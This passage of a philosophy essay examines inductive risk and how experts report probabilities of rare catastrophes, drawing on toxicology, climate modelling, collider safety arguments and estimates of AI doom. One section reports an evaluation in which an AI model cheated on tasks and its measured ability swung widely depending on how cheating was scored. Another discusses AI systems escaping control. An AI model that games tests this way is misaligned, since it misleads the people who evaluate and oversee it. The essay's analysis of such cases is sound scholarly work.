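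The usual response is that an assessor who is unsure of a probability can build her doubt into the figure. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, argues that uncertainty about a probability reduces to ordinary uncertainty. If an assessor thinks the chance of an accident is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, she can average the two and report about 1 in 2,000.

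This is correct for a single decision, but the average leaves out two things a government may need to know. One is how useful further research would be. A coin known to be fair and a coin of completely unknown bias both have a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. After ten heads in a row, the chance is still 50 per cent for the fair coin but about 92 per cent for the other. MacGillivray therefore suggests that assessors also report how far they expect new data to change their estimates.

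The average can also mislead anyone who plans to repeat the activity. If the risk were 1 in 2,000 each time, a thousand repetitions would carry a 39 per cent chance of at least one accident. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 every time or one in a million every time, the chance is about 32 per cent. An assessor can avoid both problems by reporting the two possible risks and the weight she gives each, but then she has more figures to justify.

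### Accepting a claim without acting on it

Isaac Levi thought that Jeffrey had given up too much. Scientists do seem to accept some claims, such as that smoking causes cancer, and to build on them in later work. Levi wanted to keep acceptance but deny that it required moral judgments. Audi (1982) explains in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* that Levi's central objection to Rudner was that someone can accept a hypothesis without choosing to act on it for any particular purpose. In *Does inductive risk make the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, an earlier draft of their defence of the ideal, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) follow Levi in arguing that Rudner relies on an unstated premise, that to accept a hypothesis is to choose to act on it for some specific purpose. Without that premise, the harm a wrong action would do has no obvious bearing on what a scientist should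 accept.

Levi agreed that scientists need some minimum probability before they accept a claim, but he denied that their own values, or those of the people they serve, must determine it. He argued that once scientists commit themselves to rules of inference, they need make no further value judgments. In his later work he treated acceptance as a way of pursuing two aims of inquiry, gaining information and avoiding error. These aims conflict, since a scientist who accepts nothing avoids error but gains no information. Balancing them requires a value judgment, but the value-free ideal permits it because the values involved are epistemic.

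Accepting a claim and acting on it are separable in practice. Engineers use Newton's mechanics every day, although they know it is strictly false, because more accurate theories would make their work harder. Audi writes that "one may embrace before one is ready to trust," and describes a scientist who accepts that a new drug is not toxic but plans to test it further. Meanwhile, she declines to support its general use, though she might take it herself in an emergency.

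This account works well for research that nobody is about to use, but it is less useful to a safety panel. If the panel tells a government that it accepts the hypothesis that an experiment is safe, the government will take this as permission to go ahead. The panel could add that it accepts the hypothesis only for scientific purposes, but the government would then have to ask how probable a disaster is, which is the question Jeffrey wanted scientists to answer.

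Accepting a claim also discards its probability, which matters a great deal for rare disasters. Audi discusses the lottery paradox, in which someone accepts every claim with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. Before a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, this person accepts of each ticket that it will lose, while knowing that one will win. If 1,000 unrelated projects each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, a regulator with the same rule would accept of each project that it will not cause one, even though the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. A regulator who kept the probabilities could calculate this combined risk.

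### Hedging until no reasonable doubt is left

In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz proposed a more flexible version of Jeffrey's strategy. Jeffrey wanted a probability for every hypothesis, but often nobody can justify one. Betz replied that scientists can instead give a range or an order of magnitude, say only that an outcome is possible, or make a claim conditional on an assumption. An engineer who can't say that a dam will hold might be able to say that it will hold in any flood smaller than the one in 1950, provided that the owners maintain it. Betz argued that scientists should weaken a claim in this way until it is beyond reasonable doubt, like the everyday facts that people rely on whatever is at stake. They would then run no inductive risk worth worrying about, so they wouldn't need moral values to manage it.

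Betz had a political reason for wanting this. People depend on science when they make choices about their own lives, and he feared that they would lose some autonomy if moral assumptions shaped the findings. Dressel develops this worry in *Inductive risk* (2022). If scientists' own values affect what they report, they may rule out options that people who never agreed to those values would have wanted to consider.

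The main difficulty is that hedging also requires an evidential standard. "Beyond reasonable doubt", for example, is a threshold that criminal courts set high to protect the innocent. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, make the related point that the more scientists hedge, the less likely they are to be wrong, but the less they tell anyone. An assessor can be certain that the probability of a disaster is between 0 and 100 per cent, and can be fairly sure that it is between one in a billion and 1 in 100, but neither range helps a government with a threshold of 1 in 10,000. To say anything helpful she has to narrow the range, which increases the risk of leaving out the true probability.

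Betz has a reasonable answer for ordinary risks. An adviser can often find a claim that is worth making and that no sensible person doubts, and she doesn't need a moral theory to report that the sea level is rising. Catastrophes are harder because a doubt too small to count as reasonable in everyday life can still be large enough to matter. A one-in-a-million chance of being mistaken would not make a witness unreliable. But if an experiment would save 1,000 lives and might kill everyone now alive, the expected deaths exceed the lives saved when the chance of catastrophe is above about one in 8 million. A one-in-a-million doubt about the experiment's safety is eight times that. The adviser could report this doubt too, but she would have to estimate how large it is, and that estimate is unlikely to be beyond reasonable doubt.

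### Fitting beliefs into reporting categories

Katie Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) offers another reply, defending Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Steele generalises his assumption about how scientists communicate their results, so her argument does not require them to accept or reject hypotheses outright. An adviser's beliefs may be subtle and complicated, but she has to express them in the categories her report uses. If none fits exactly, she must choose one that may mislead in one direction or the other, and she has reason to consider which mistake would do more harm.

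The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, uses categories of this kind. "Unlikely" means a probability of 0 to 33 per cent, "very unlikely" 0 to 10 per cent and "exceptionally unlikely" 0 to 1 per cent. Suppose an author thinks the chance of some disaster is roughly 10 per cent, give or take a few points. Her evidence doesn't settle which term to use. "Very unlikely" may make the risk sound smaller than it is. "Unlikely" is certainly true, but it would also be true if the chance were three times as high.

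The scale is particularly unsuitable for catastrophes because risks of nine in a thousand and one in a billion both count as "exceptionally unlikely". The first may be far above a government's threshold and the second far below it. A panel that applied these terms to human extinction could therefore conceal whether the risk exceeded that threshold.

Readers don't always understand the terms as the IPCC intends, either. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* describes an experiment in which people read sentences from the 2007 report and gave a number for each probability term. Their numbers differed significantly from the IPCC's official meanings, even when they had the guidelines in front of them. The IPCC also grades its findings by "confidence", a separate, qualitative scale. Dethier (2023) writes in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language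 in IPCC Reports* that scientists, including some who wrote the reports, worry that the difference between confidence and likelihood is unclear both to the authors who must make the judgments and to readers.

Experts can solve much of this problem by using numbers. Only convention prevents an author from writing "about 10 per cent" or "about 1 in 3,000", and the finer the categories are, the less harm she can do by choosing the wrong one. But few people have beliefs as exact as the numbers they write down. Hicks and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Steel for the point that degrees of belief are often indeterminate and may not even obey the laws of probability. An expert who feels that a disaster is "very improbable, but not absurdly so" has to turn that feeling into a figure, and 1 in 1,000 may express it as well as 1 in 10,000. If a government's threshold lies between the two, her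 choice of figure will determine whether the risk exceeds it.

### An argument about risk assessment

MacGillivray's paper, published in a journal for professional risk assessors, defends the division of labour as they practise it. He argues that assessors should aim only to match reality when they weigh evidence, estimate quantities and choose models. He doesn't claim that decisions about risk can be free of values, since someone has to choose which risks to study, which precautions to consider and how to compare the consequences.

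He thinks Rudner's followers have an outdated picture of regulation, in which scientists declare a substance safe or dangerous and the government then permits or bans it. American food law once came close to this with the Delaney Clause, which forbade any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The clause became unworkable as chemists detected more and more carcinogens in food and toxicologists found that some were far more potent than others. Regulators now mostly want to know how large a risk is and what each possible response would achieve.

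MacGillivray's best argument updates the vaccine example. A town at risk of floods could build levees, improve its evacuation plans or move its residents elsewhere. Overestimating the risk does little harm if the town responds by improving its plans, but a great deal if it moves everybody. An assessor can't know which way to err unless she knows what the town will do, and the town won't decide until it has her estimate. Even if she did know, other people might use her figures for something else. MacGillivray thinks producing a separate estimate for each possible response would be hopelessly complicated.

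If an assessor leans towards caution, her caution may also be counted twice. Suppose a ministry has considered how bad a disaster would be and decided to approve a project only if the probability of disaster is below 1 in 2,000. The assessor's best estimate is 1 in 10,000, but she multiplies it by ten to be safe and reports 1 in 1,000. The ministry cancels a project that it should have approved by its own standards. Without knowing it, the ministry has in effect applied a threshold of 1 in 20,000, as though the loss were about ten times worse than it believed.

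MacGillivray wants assessors to run several models, show how the results change with each doubtful assumption, and pass all of this to a separate analysis in which the government states its values openly. He concedes that assessors can rarely quantify every uncertainty. Where even the structure of a problem is poorly understood, he thinks that using these methods to find a single best policy would be an act of faith. He also notes that agencies often tell assessors which methods to use, so individual assessors have less freedom than philosophers suppose. But he accepts that the argument from inductive risk then applies to the institutions that write the rules, and he finds it more sensible there.

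In their reply, Hicks and colleagues accept some of the criticism. Philosophers have too often written as if excessive regulation cost nobody but industry, when it can also harm people's health by making them poorer or by using up public money. They deny that formal methods remove the need for judgment. An assessor who runs several models must decide which ones and how many. She must decide which data are reliable enough to include, and when to stop looking for further sources of error. No formula settles all of these questions, and each answer makes some mistakes more likely and others less so. (How such choices affect an estimate is a large subject in itself.)

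Hicks and colleagues also reject the objection that assessors can't foresee the results of their errors. Douglas asked scientists to consider only the consequences they could reasonably foresee. Hicks and colleagues compare this duty with the duty to obtain informed consent from experimental subjects, which is often hard to fulfil but which nobody denies. They suggest that assessors need help with inductive risk, like the training, guidelines and review boards that universities have set up to help researchers obtain consent.

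MacGillivray is right that an assessor should not report a higher probability than she believes because a disaster would be terrible, whether or not the threshold is partly a moral matter. Hicks and colleagues are right that moral reasons bear on the work she does before reaching that probability. If she has time to check only one more calculation, she should usually check the one that might reveal a way for thousands of people to die, and that is a moral reason for her choice. She may use her values to decide what to check more closely, but not to decide the result. Even so, what she checks will affect what she finds, so her final probability may differ from the one she would have reached with different values.

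### Two premises

Uygun Tunç and Tunç separate two claims that people often run together in the argument against the value-free ideal, and they reject both. The first is that science has no standards of its own for deciding non-arbitrarily how much evidence is enough. The second is that social values may legitimately decide this instead. The first could be true and the second false, since a gap in scientific standards does not by itself make it legitimate to fill that gap with social values.

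Uygun Tunç and Tunç answer the first in the earlier draft by arguing that scientists have good scientific reasons for their thresholds. Particle physicists announce a discovery only if chance alone would produce such a strong signal no more than about once in 3.5 million attempts, while psychologists commonly accept one in twenty. Some philosophers take this difference as a sign that the thresholds are arbitrary. Uygun Tunç and Tunç reply that researchers in both fields apply the same theory of error to different circumstances, such as how much data they can collect and what share of their hypotheses are likely to be true.

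The share of tested hypotheses that are true makes a large difference to the proportion of findings that are wrong. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, at the 5 per cent level, with studies that detect a real effect 80 per cent of the time. They will make 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so more than a third will be wrong. If 500 of the hypotheses were true, they would make 400 true findings and 25 false ones, and only about 6 per cent would be wrong. A field that tests many unlikely hypotheses therefore has a nonpolitical reason to be stricter about evidence.

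But these facts do not determine the threshold by themselves. If the psychologists in the first case switch to the 1 per cent level and collect no more data, their studies will detect about 59 per cent of real effects. They will make 9 false findings instead of 45, but lose 21 true ones. The change is worthwhile if a false finding is at least about 0.6 times as bad as a missed one. Someone has to judge whether it is, because the sample sizes and the share of true hypotheses do not settle the question. In pure research, scientists can decide by asking which mistake would slow down their field more, as Hempel and Levi thought they could. But if the studies are about the side effects of a drug already on sale, a missed finding may lead to deaths, which matter more than any delay to pharmacology. So the first claim is too strong for science in general but largely right for science that people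 are about to act on.

Against the second claim, Uygun Tunç and Tunç ask how far values may move a threshold. Researchers can find evidence for anything if they loosen their standards enough. In 2011 the psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed how far this could go by producing evidence that listening to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" makes people younger. Researchers can also dismiss any evidence they dislike by tightening their standards enough. Douglas forbids scientists to use values as a substitute for evidence, but an extreme enough threshold has the same effect, so there must be some limit. They argue that an epistemic limit would bring back the value-free ideal, while any other limit would do nothing to prevent wishful thinking. People would also find it hard to agree on a moral limit. Even avoiding harm matters more to liberals than to conservatives when it conflicts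 with other values.

This objection is strong against thresholds that scientists build into their findings, but much weaker against public ones. If a toxicologist reports only that a chemical is "not harmful", readers can't tell whether she had good evidence or an extreme threshold. But when a published estimate puts the chance of harm at 1 in 500 and a government permits the chemical anyway, critics can work out how it must have weighed the benefits against the harm, and they can attack that judgment without disputing the toxicology. The objection therefore supports Jeffrey's proposal more than it supports a return to plain acceptance, because experts who publish probabilities can't as easily apply social values without readers seeing it.

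### How far the roles come apart

Dressel asks whether a perfect scientist, who always updates her beliefs correctly and chooses whatever has the highest expected value, would have to make moral judgments. He concludes that she would not have to, at least not in a way that refutes the value-free ideal, but that in some cases she should. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, also defends Jeffrey, drawing on recent theories of rational belief. Logically, then, a scientist can assign a probability to a disaster without having a view about how bad it would be.

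In practice, assessors can't completely separate probabilities from values, because they have to stop investigating at some point and put vague opinions into definite words. Whether this matters depends on the decision. Suppose competent and honest assessors could defend any figure from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000. If the government accepts risks below 1 in 1,000, it will go ahead whichever figure they report, so the values that influenced their choice make no difference. If its threshold is 1 in 10,000, those values could decide the outcome. In that case, assessors should publish the whole range, so that the government knows the evidence does not settle the question and the government must decide how to deal with the uncertainty. Assessors would still have to choose the end points of the range, but starting it at 1 in 60,000 instead of 1 in 50,000 would not affect this decision.

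People who receive a full report of this kind have to say how bad the possible disaster would be and how much they would give up to avoid it, which politicians often prefer not to say in public. They have to understand the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, even though both sound negligible. They also have to stop asking scientists whether something is safe, because a scientist can't answer without choosing a threshold for them.

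Researchers disagree about whether officials can do all this. MacGillivray cites a founder of cancer risk assessment who believed that officials dislike uncertainty because it makes their decisions harder to defend, and another researcher who found them surprisingly receptive to it. MacGillivray thinks that officials share the responsibility for understanding uncertainty, and that a report that hides it is misleading whatever they would prefer. This seems right, but it does not help an adviser whose minister reads only the first line. If she expects him to treat "1 in 2,000" as "no", she has to decide whether to state the risk more forcefully, and she can hardly decide without considering what will happen if he misunderstands.

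Some decisions also leave no time for a report. When an earthquake strikes under the sea, the staff of a tsunami warning centre may have only a few minutes to decide whether to sound the sirens, which can't convey a probability. A government can set a threshold years in advance, so that the sirens sound whenever the estimated chance of a dangerous wave is above, for example, 5 per cent. The seismologist on duty then supplies only the estimate. If the government sets no threshold, she has to choose one herself, and her choice will depend on her own view of how many false alarms are worth accepting to save a life.

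## Judgment inside the probability estimates

A seismologist who reports a 6 per cent chance of a dangerous wave leaves the government to decide whether to sound the sirens. But she had to make several judgments to reach that figure, and her instruments may not have settled all of them. She may have settled the rest without relying on her moral values, by following a convention, using the quickest method, or reporting two figures instead of one. When the evidence leaves a choice open, we still have to ask whether anything other than values could settle it.

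### Three readings of the same slides

Pathologists examined the liver slides from Dow Chemical's dioxin study three times. Douglas gives the number of female rats that they classified as having liver tumours:

| Daily dose, in nanograms per kilogram of body weight | 1978 reading | 1980 reading | 1990 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
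| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

Toxicologists measure the effect of dioxin by comparing dosed rats with undosed ones. This removes some of the disagreement between readings, because a pathologist who is quick to call something a tumour will find more tumours in both groups. At 10 nanograms, the 1980 count is three times the 1990 count, but its excess over the undosed rats is only a little more than twice as large, at about 35 percentage points against 16. At 100 nanograms, the 1978 reading gives a larger excess than the 1980 reading, 58 points against 52, so the 1980 reading was not the more alarming at every dose.

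In all three readings, tumours were slightly less common among rats given the lowest dose than among the undosed rats, but there were too few rats to show that small amounts are harmless. Dioxin might resemble radiation, where a single hit can produce a mutant cell that grows into a tumour. Toxicologists usually test doses that are ten times apart, so if they miss a real effect at one dose, they may set the "safe" level at least ten times too high.

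Douglas says a pathologist with a borderline slide should weigh the harm that each mistake would do, which is right if the pathologist has to give one answer or the other. But the pathologist could put borderline slides in a separate category, and a regulator could then calculate the risk with and without them. The pathologist would still have to decide which slides were borderline, but a mistake about that would do less harm because the doubtful cases would remain visible. The evidence didn't settle the classification, and the pathologists had to use values to settle it only because they reported a single count.

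A bigger study would have reduced the uncertainty about low doses. But Douglas reports that a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million, and nobody can determine from the results, however they are presented, whether better evidence about dioxin is worth another $3 million.

### Priorities built into models

Doubtful choices in a large computer model can be harder to find than a pathologist's doubtful slides, because people may not remember where they made them. The philosophers Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg argue that this affects both the predictions of climate models and the estimates of how uncertain those predictions are. The blog post *why values and science* (2016) explains their argument with a simple case. Programmers add a module for surface ice to a model of surface temperature, and use improvised fixes to make the two work together. Later they add a module for ocean currents,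 with more fixes that have to suit the earlier ones. If they had started with the currents, they might have ended up with a different model.

The climate models that scientists start with depend partly on what people want to know. No team can model everything equally well, so one might concentrate on temperature because its funders care more about heatwaves than rainfall. When the team adjusts the model's uncertain parameters, it will try hardest to match the temperature record. Other teams then reuse its code and its estimates. Parker and Winsberg argue in *Values and evidence* that scientists often use such models in place of their full background knowledge when they calculate how probable a hypothesis is, so the probability can depend on what an earlier team thought important.

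Suppose nine out of ten models predict that a region will not dry out. If seven of the nine inherited the same code for clouds, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent models, and an assessor who simply counts models will be too confident. She could correct for this if she knew the history of every module, but Parker and Winsberg think such corrections are often infeasible.

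Nobody in this case has changed an estimate because they feared one kind of error more than another. Parker and Winsberg accept that the influence of modeling priorities on estimates is not particularly likely to produce wishful thinking. A programmer who chooses to work on sea ice first usually doesn't know whether the choice will raise or lower somebody else's estimate of drought 20 years later. Winsberg makes a similar point about a decision in 1925 on whether to fund research into smoking and cancer. The decision would probably change how likely scientists thought the link was, but not in a predictable direction.

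The influence of social values may also be smaller than the argument suggests. Modellers base many of their choices on the computer they have, the expertise of their colleagues or the difficulty of the equations. When these choices make a precise figure unreliable, scientists can report a range, such as warming of 2 to 4 degrees instead of 2.8. A wide enough range will include the figures that a team with other priorities would have reached. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* defends a limited version of Jeffrey's proposal along these lines, in which scientists can leave the values to others if their choices of method add very little uncertainty to the estimate of uncertainty itself and their audience is unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate what they report.

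Those conditions are easier to meet for next week's weather than for a catastrophe. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of past ranges with what happened, and widen future ranges if too many missed. Nobody can do this for the end of civilisation, so an assessor who knows her range is too narrow may not know how much to widen it.

### Choosing what to represent

Harvard and Winsberg (2022), in *The Epistemic Risk in Representation*, argue that scientists should judge many of their decisions about what to include in a model or study, and how to represent it, by whether the result is adequate for its purpose. A metro map that distorts distances, for example, is useful for changing trains but not for planning a walk, and it would be odd to call it false. Similarly, a trial that compares the drugs adalimumab and methotrexate cannot show how well sulfasalazine works. The researchers have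 not made a false claim about sulfasalazine, but their choice could still harm patients whom sulfasalazine would have helped.

Harvard and Winsberg call the risk in such choices representational risk, and they reserve "inductive risk" for the risk of endorsing a false factual claim. The distinction matters for Douglas's rule that scientists interpreting data may use values only to set standards of evidence. Harvard and Winsberg conclude that her rule cannot apply to these choices, because a study's purpose is a direct reason to include one thing rather than another, and purposes reflect values.

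A June 2026 measurement of AI ability shows how much a scoring decision can matter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

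Suppose a model solves 40 tasks out of 100 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the evaluators discard those attempts, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. More data on the model's behaviour would not show which rate is correct. Someone who wants to employ it as a programmer should count cheating as failure. Someone who worries about what it could do when it ignores the rules may learn more from the 70 per cent figure. If a regulation applied to models with a time horizon above 40 hours, whether it covered GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on how cheating was scored. METR could publish all three figures and leave the choice to its readers, but a regulator would have to pick one.

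The same problem arises when researchers model catastrophes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that experts dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters. A model might include AI systems that escape control and terrorists who misuse AI, but not the slow accumulation of smaller harms that worries Kasirzadeh. Such a model could work well for comparing defences against terrorists. But if somebody adds up its branches and reports the sum as the total risk from AI, that is a factual claim, and the figure is too low if the missing branch is at all likely. Even when researchers' values justify studying only part of a risk, those values don't justify reporting the sum as the total.

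### When the safety argument may be wrong

An estimate for an unprecedented event usually depends on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They answer that the report gives the chance of catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

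P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true, is the report's one in a billion. Suppose the argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also only 1 in 1,000. The first half of the sum is about one in a billion, and the second half is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

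Doubt about the argument hardly matters for ordinary risks, but it becomes important when the estimated probability is extremely small. If the report had given a risk of 10 per cent, the same doubt would have changed it by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

An argument can fail because its theory, its model or its calculations are flawed. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out an important reaction. They made this mistake even though they had adequate theories and knew that the stakes were high. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

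To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues begin with retractions. One study of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws may be higher. The rate may be lower for a report on whether an experiment could destroy the Earth, because biomedical papers may be less reliable than physics papers and few are checked as thoroughly as such a report. Longer arguments also have more chances to go wrong. If each of 30 steps has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there is about a 0.3 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a more pessimistic estimate of a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance of error for the safety assessment of a particle collider.

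The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | about 11 in a billion |
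| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |

An engineer's proof that a bridge will stand can contain an error without the bridge falling down. So a 1 in 100 chance that a safety assessment is wrong does not mean a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reasonably treats the chance of a flaw as a rough upper bound on the risk, but the best estimate may be far lower. If the argument failed, an assessor would have to estimate the risk from whatever else she knew about the hazard, which might be very little for an unfamiliar experiment.

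This calculation has so far involved no value judgments, which Ord and colleagues introduce separately as a limit on the expected number of deaths. If a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, roughly the world's population when they wrote, and society will accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster must be below about 1.5 in ten million. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the experiment is acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is below about 0.15 per cent. Society has to choose the limit of 1,000, but it is up to physicists to determine whether the chance is below 0.15 per cent, and they may not be able to.

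Doubt about an argument can in general lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but there is almost no room below one in a billion, so nearly any other figure would be higher. A critic might also say that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the method to their own argument. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept the report's one in a billion, the remaining 10 per cent still raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

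Assessors can reduce the problem by adding a second, independent argument. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is 1 in 1,000, the overall risk falls from about one in a million to about two in a billion. But arguments are rarely this independent. If both rely on a theory that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the overall risk cannot fall much below one in ten million, however carefully assessors check the rest. An assessor who fears a catastrophe therefore has good reason to look for arguments that share as few assumptions as possible.

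### Estimates for events without precedent

For most threats to civilisation, no simple argument establishes safety, so assessors must estimate the probability of catastrophe from whatever evidence they have. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, review the methods, which include extrapolating from past events, building models and collecting expert opinion. Extrapolation is most useful for hazards such as supervolcanoes and asteroids, which leave traces of past disasters. But humans have never gone extinct, so assessors must still judge how likely an eruption of a given size would be to kill everyone. The record is also biased, because we would not exist to observe a catastrophe that had wiped out our ancestors. Such events will therefore look rarer than they are.

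Rowe and Beard suggest matching the kind of estimate to its use. A government deciding which of two threats to tackle first only needs to know which is more likely. Groups that want to cooperate may only need to agree on an upper or lower limit. A cost-benefit analysis needs a number, but one meant to draw attention to a neglected problem may be unsuitable.

Rowe and Beard cite an estimate, with 90 per cent confidence, that the annual chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001 and 7 per cent. If the annual chance stayed the same for 50 years, the chance of such a war in that period would be between 0.05 and 97 per cent. Rowe and Beard think officials should take such a wide range seriously, because researchers have been unable to rule out a very high risk. Officials may instead ignore it because they consider it uninformative.

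Officials also tend to turn ranges into single figures. The midpoint of this range is 3.5 per cent. Someone who thinks in orders of magnitude might prefer the geometric mean, about 0.08 per cent, roughly 40 times lower. This choice doesn't have to depend on values. For a single decision, the right figure to use with the formula *B*/(*B* + *L*) is the average of the possible risks, weighted by how likely each one is. Officials can't calculate that average from the end points alone, so the assessor should supply it or publish the whole distribution.

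A single figure can also hide how lopsided a distribution is. An assessor might think there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk from some technology is 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is 50 per cent. She could truthfully write either that the risk is very probably 0.1 per cent or that it averages about 5 per cent. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay on catastrophe from out-of-control AI, Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6 per cent but prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. This wording conveys more of the uncertainty, but it would also be true of the imaginary assessor's estimate, even though its average is about 5 per cent, so a reader who has to make a decision needs the average too.

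### Survival stories

Another way to estimate an unfamiliar risk is to break it into parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list four ways in which humanity might survive advanced AI:

1. Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that allow humans to survive.
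4. People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy us.

Humanity is doomed only if all four layers of protection fail. The probability of doom is therefore the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of working when its turn comes, the probability of doom is 6.25 per cent. An optimist who puts each chance at 90 per cent gets 1 in 10,000, while a pessimist who puts each at 10 per cent gets about 66 per cent. A ninefold difference in their estimates for each layer produces a more than 6,000-fold difference in the probability of doom.

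Cappelen and colleagues argue that 90 per cent confidence in every layer is far too high, and that the risk is at least about 5 per cent. To keep the risk below 5 per cent, even someone who puts the chance of a scientific barrier or a ban at 80 per cent must be more than 75 per cent sure that one of the last two stories will work. By "doom" they mean extinction, near-extinction or a loss of human autonomy over the next few thousand years, so their figures will be higher than estimates of extinction this century.

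They say that their approach shifts the burden of proof to sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive. As Vredenburgh observes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, they start from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy us and then look for ways we might survive. The starting point matters most to someone who has no idea what numbers to use. Suppose she thinks instead that humanity must avoid four separate dangers: terrorists with AI, systems that escape control, a war over AI and a gradual loss of power to machines. If she gives each a 50 per cent chance of being avoided, the chance of survival is 6.25 per cent and the chance of doom is about 94 per cent. She is equally ignorant in both cases, so her answer depends only on which list she starts with.

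In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) finds the same sensitivity within the original list. Our best hope of overseeing powerful AI may be to use other AI, but that works only if the other AI has acceptable goals, so this kind of oversight fails if the third story has failed. Someone who gave oversight a 50 per cent chance and thought half of that depended on AI should now give it 25 per cent, which raises the risk of doom from 6.25 to 9.4 per cent. Splitting oversight into three kinds, one of which depends on a ban, raises the risk to 10.4 per cent. But there may be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Adding one with a 50 per cent chance of success halves the original 6.25 per cent to about 3 per cent, and adding four reduces it to 0.4 per cent.

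Grossi is too pessimistic in concluding that we probably cannot give a number or even a range for the risk of doom without some assumption about the unlisted survival stories. Adding more ways to survive can only lower the result, so if the numbers for the four listed stories are right, their product is an upper limit. His objection has most force against somebody who picks 50 per cent out of ignorance, but Cappelen and colleagues give reasons for doubting each story, such as the difficulty of stopping a race between AI developers. Those reasons support some numbers better than others, though they are too loose to establish whether the right figure for a story is 40 or 60 per cent.

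Even these short calculations contain errors. Cappelen and colleagues write that if each story has a 5 to 25 per cent chance of success, the risk of doom is between roughly 24 and 81 per cent, but the lower figure should be about 32. Grossi calls the rise from 6.25 to 9.4 per cent an increase of roughly a third, but it is about a half. Neither error affects the argument, but both are examples of the calculation mistakes that Ord and colleagues warn about in risk estimates.

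### Whether the numbers are too unreliable for policy

More research may not narrow these ranges soon. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that uncertainty about AI systems is likely to last as long as developers keep using current methods, because laboratory tests cannot show for certain how a system will behave elsewhere. However, it says that detailed scenarios should reduce the uncertainty somewhat.

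The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should not use such estimates at all. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with the record of small impacts. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no records of similar events and no comparable theory of how AI will develop and how people will govern it, so they rely on their own judgment, and they disagree widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more. Participants had a financial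 incentive to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

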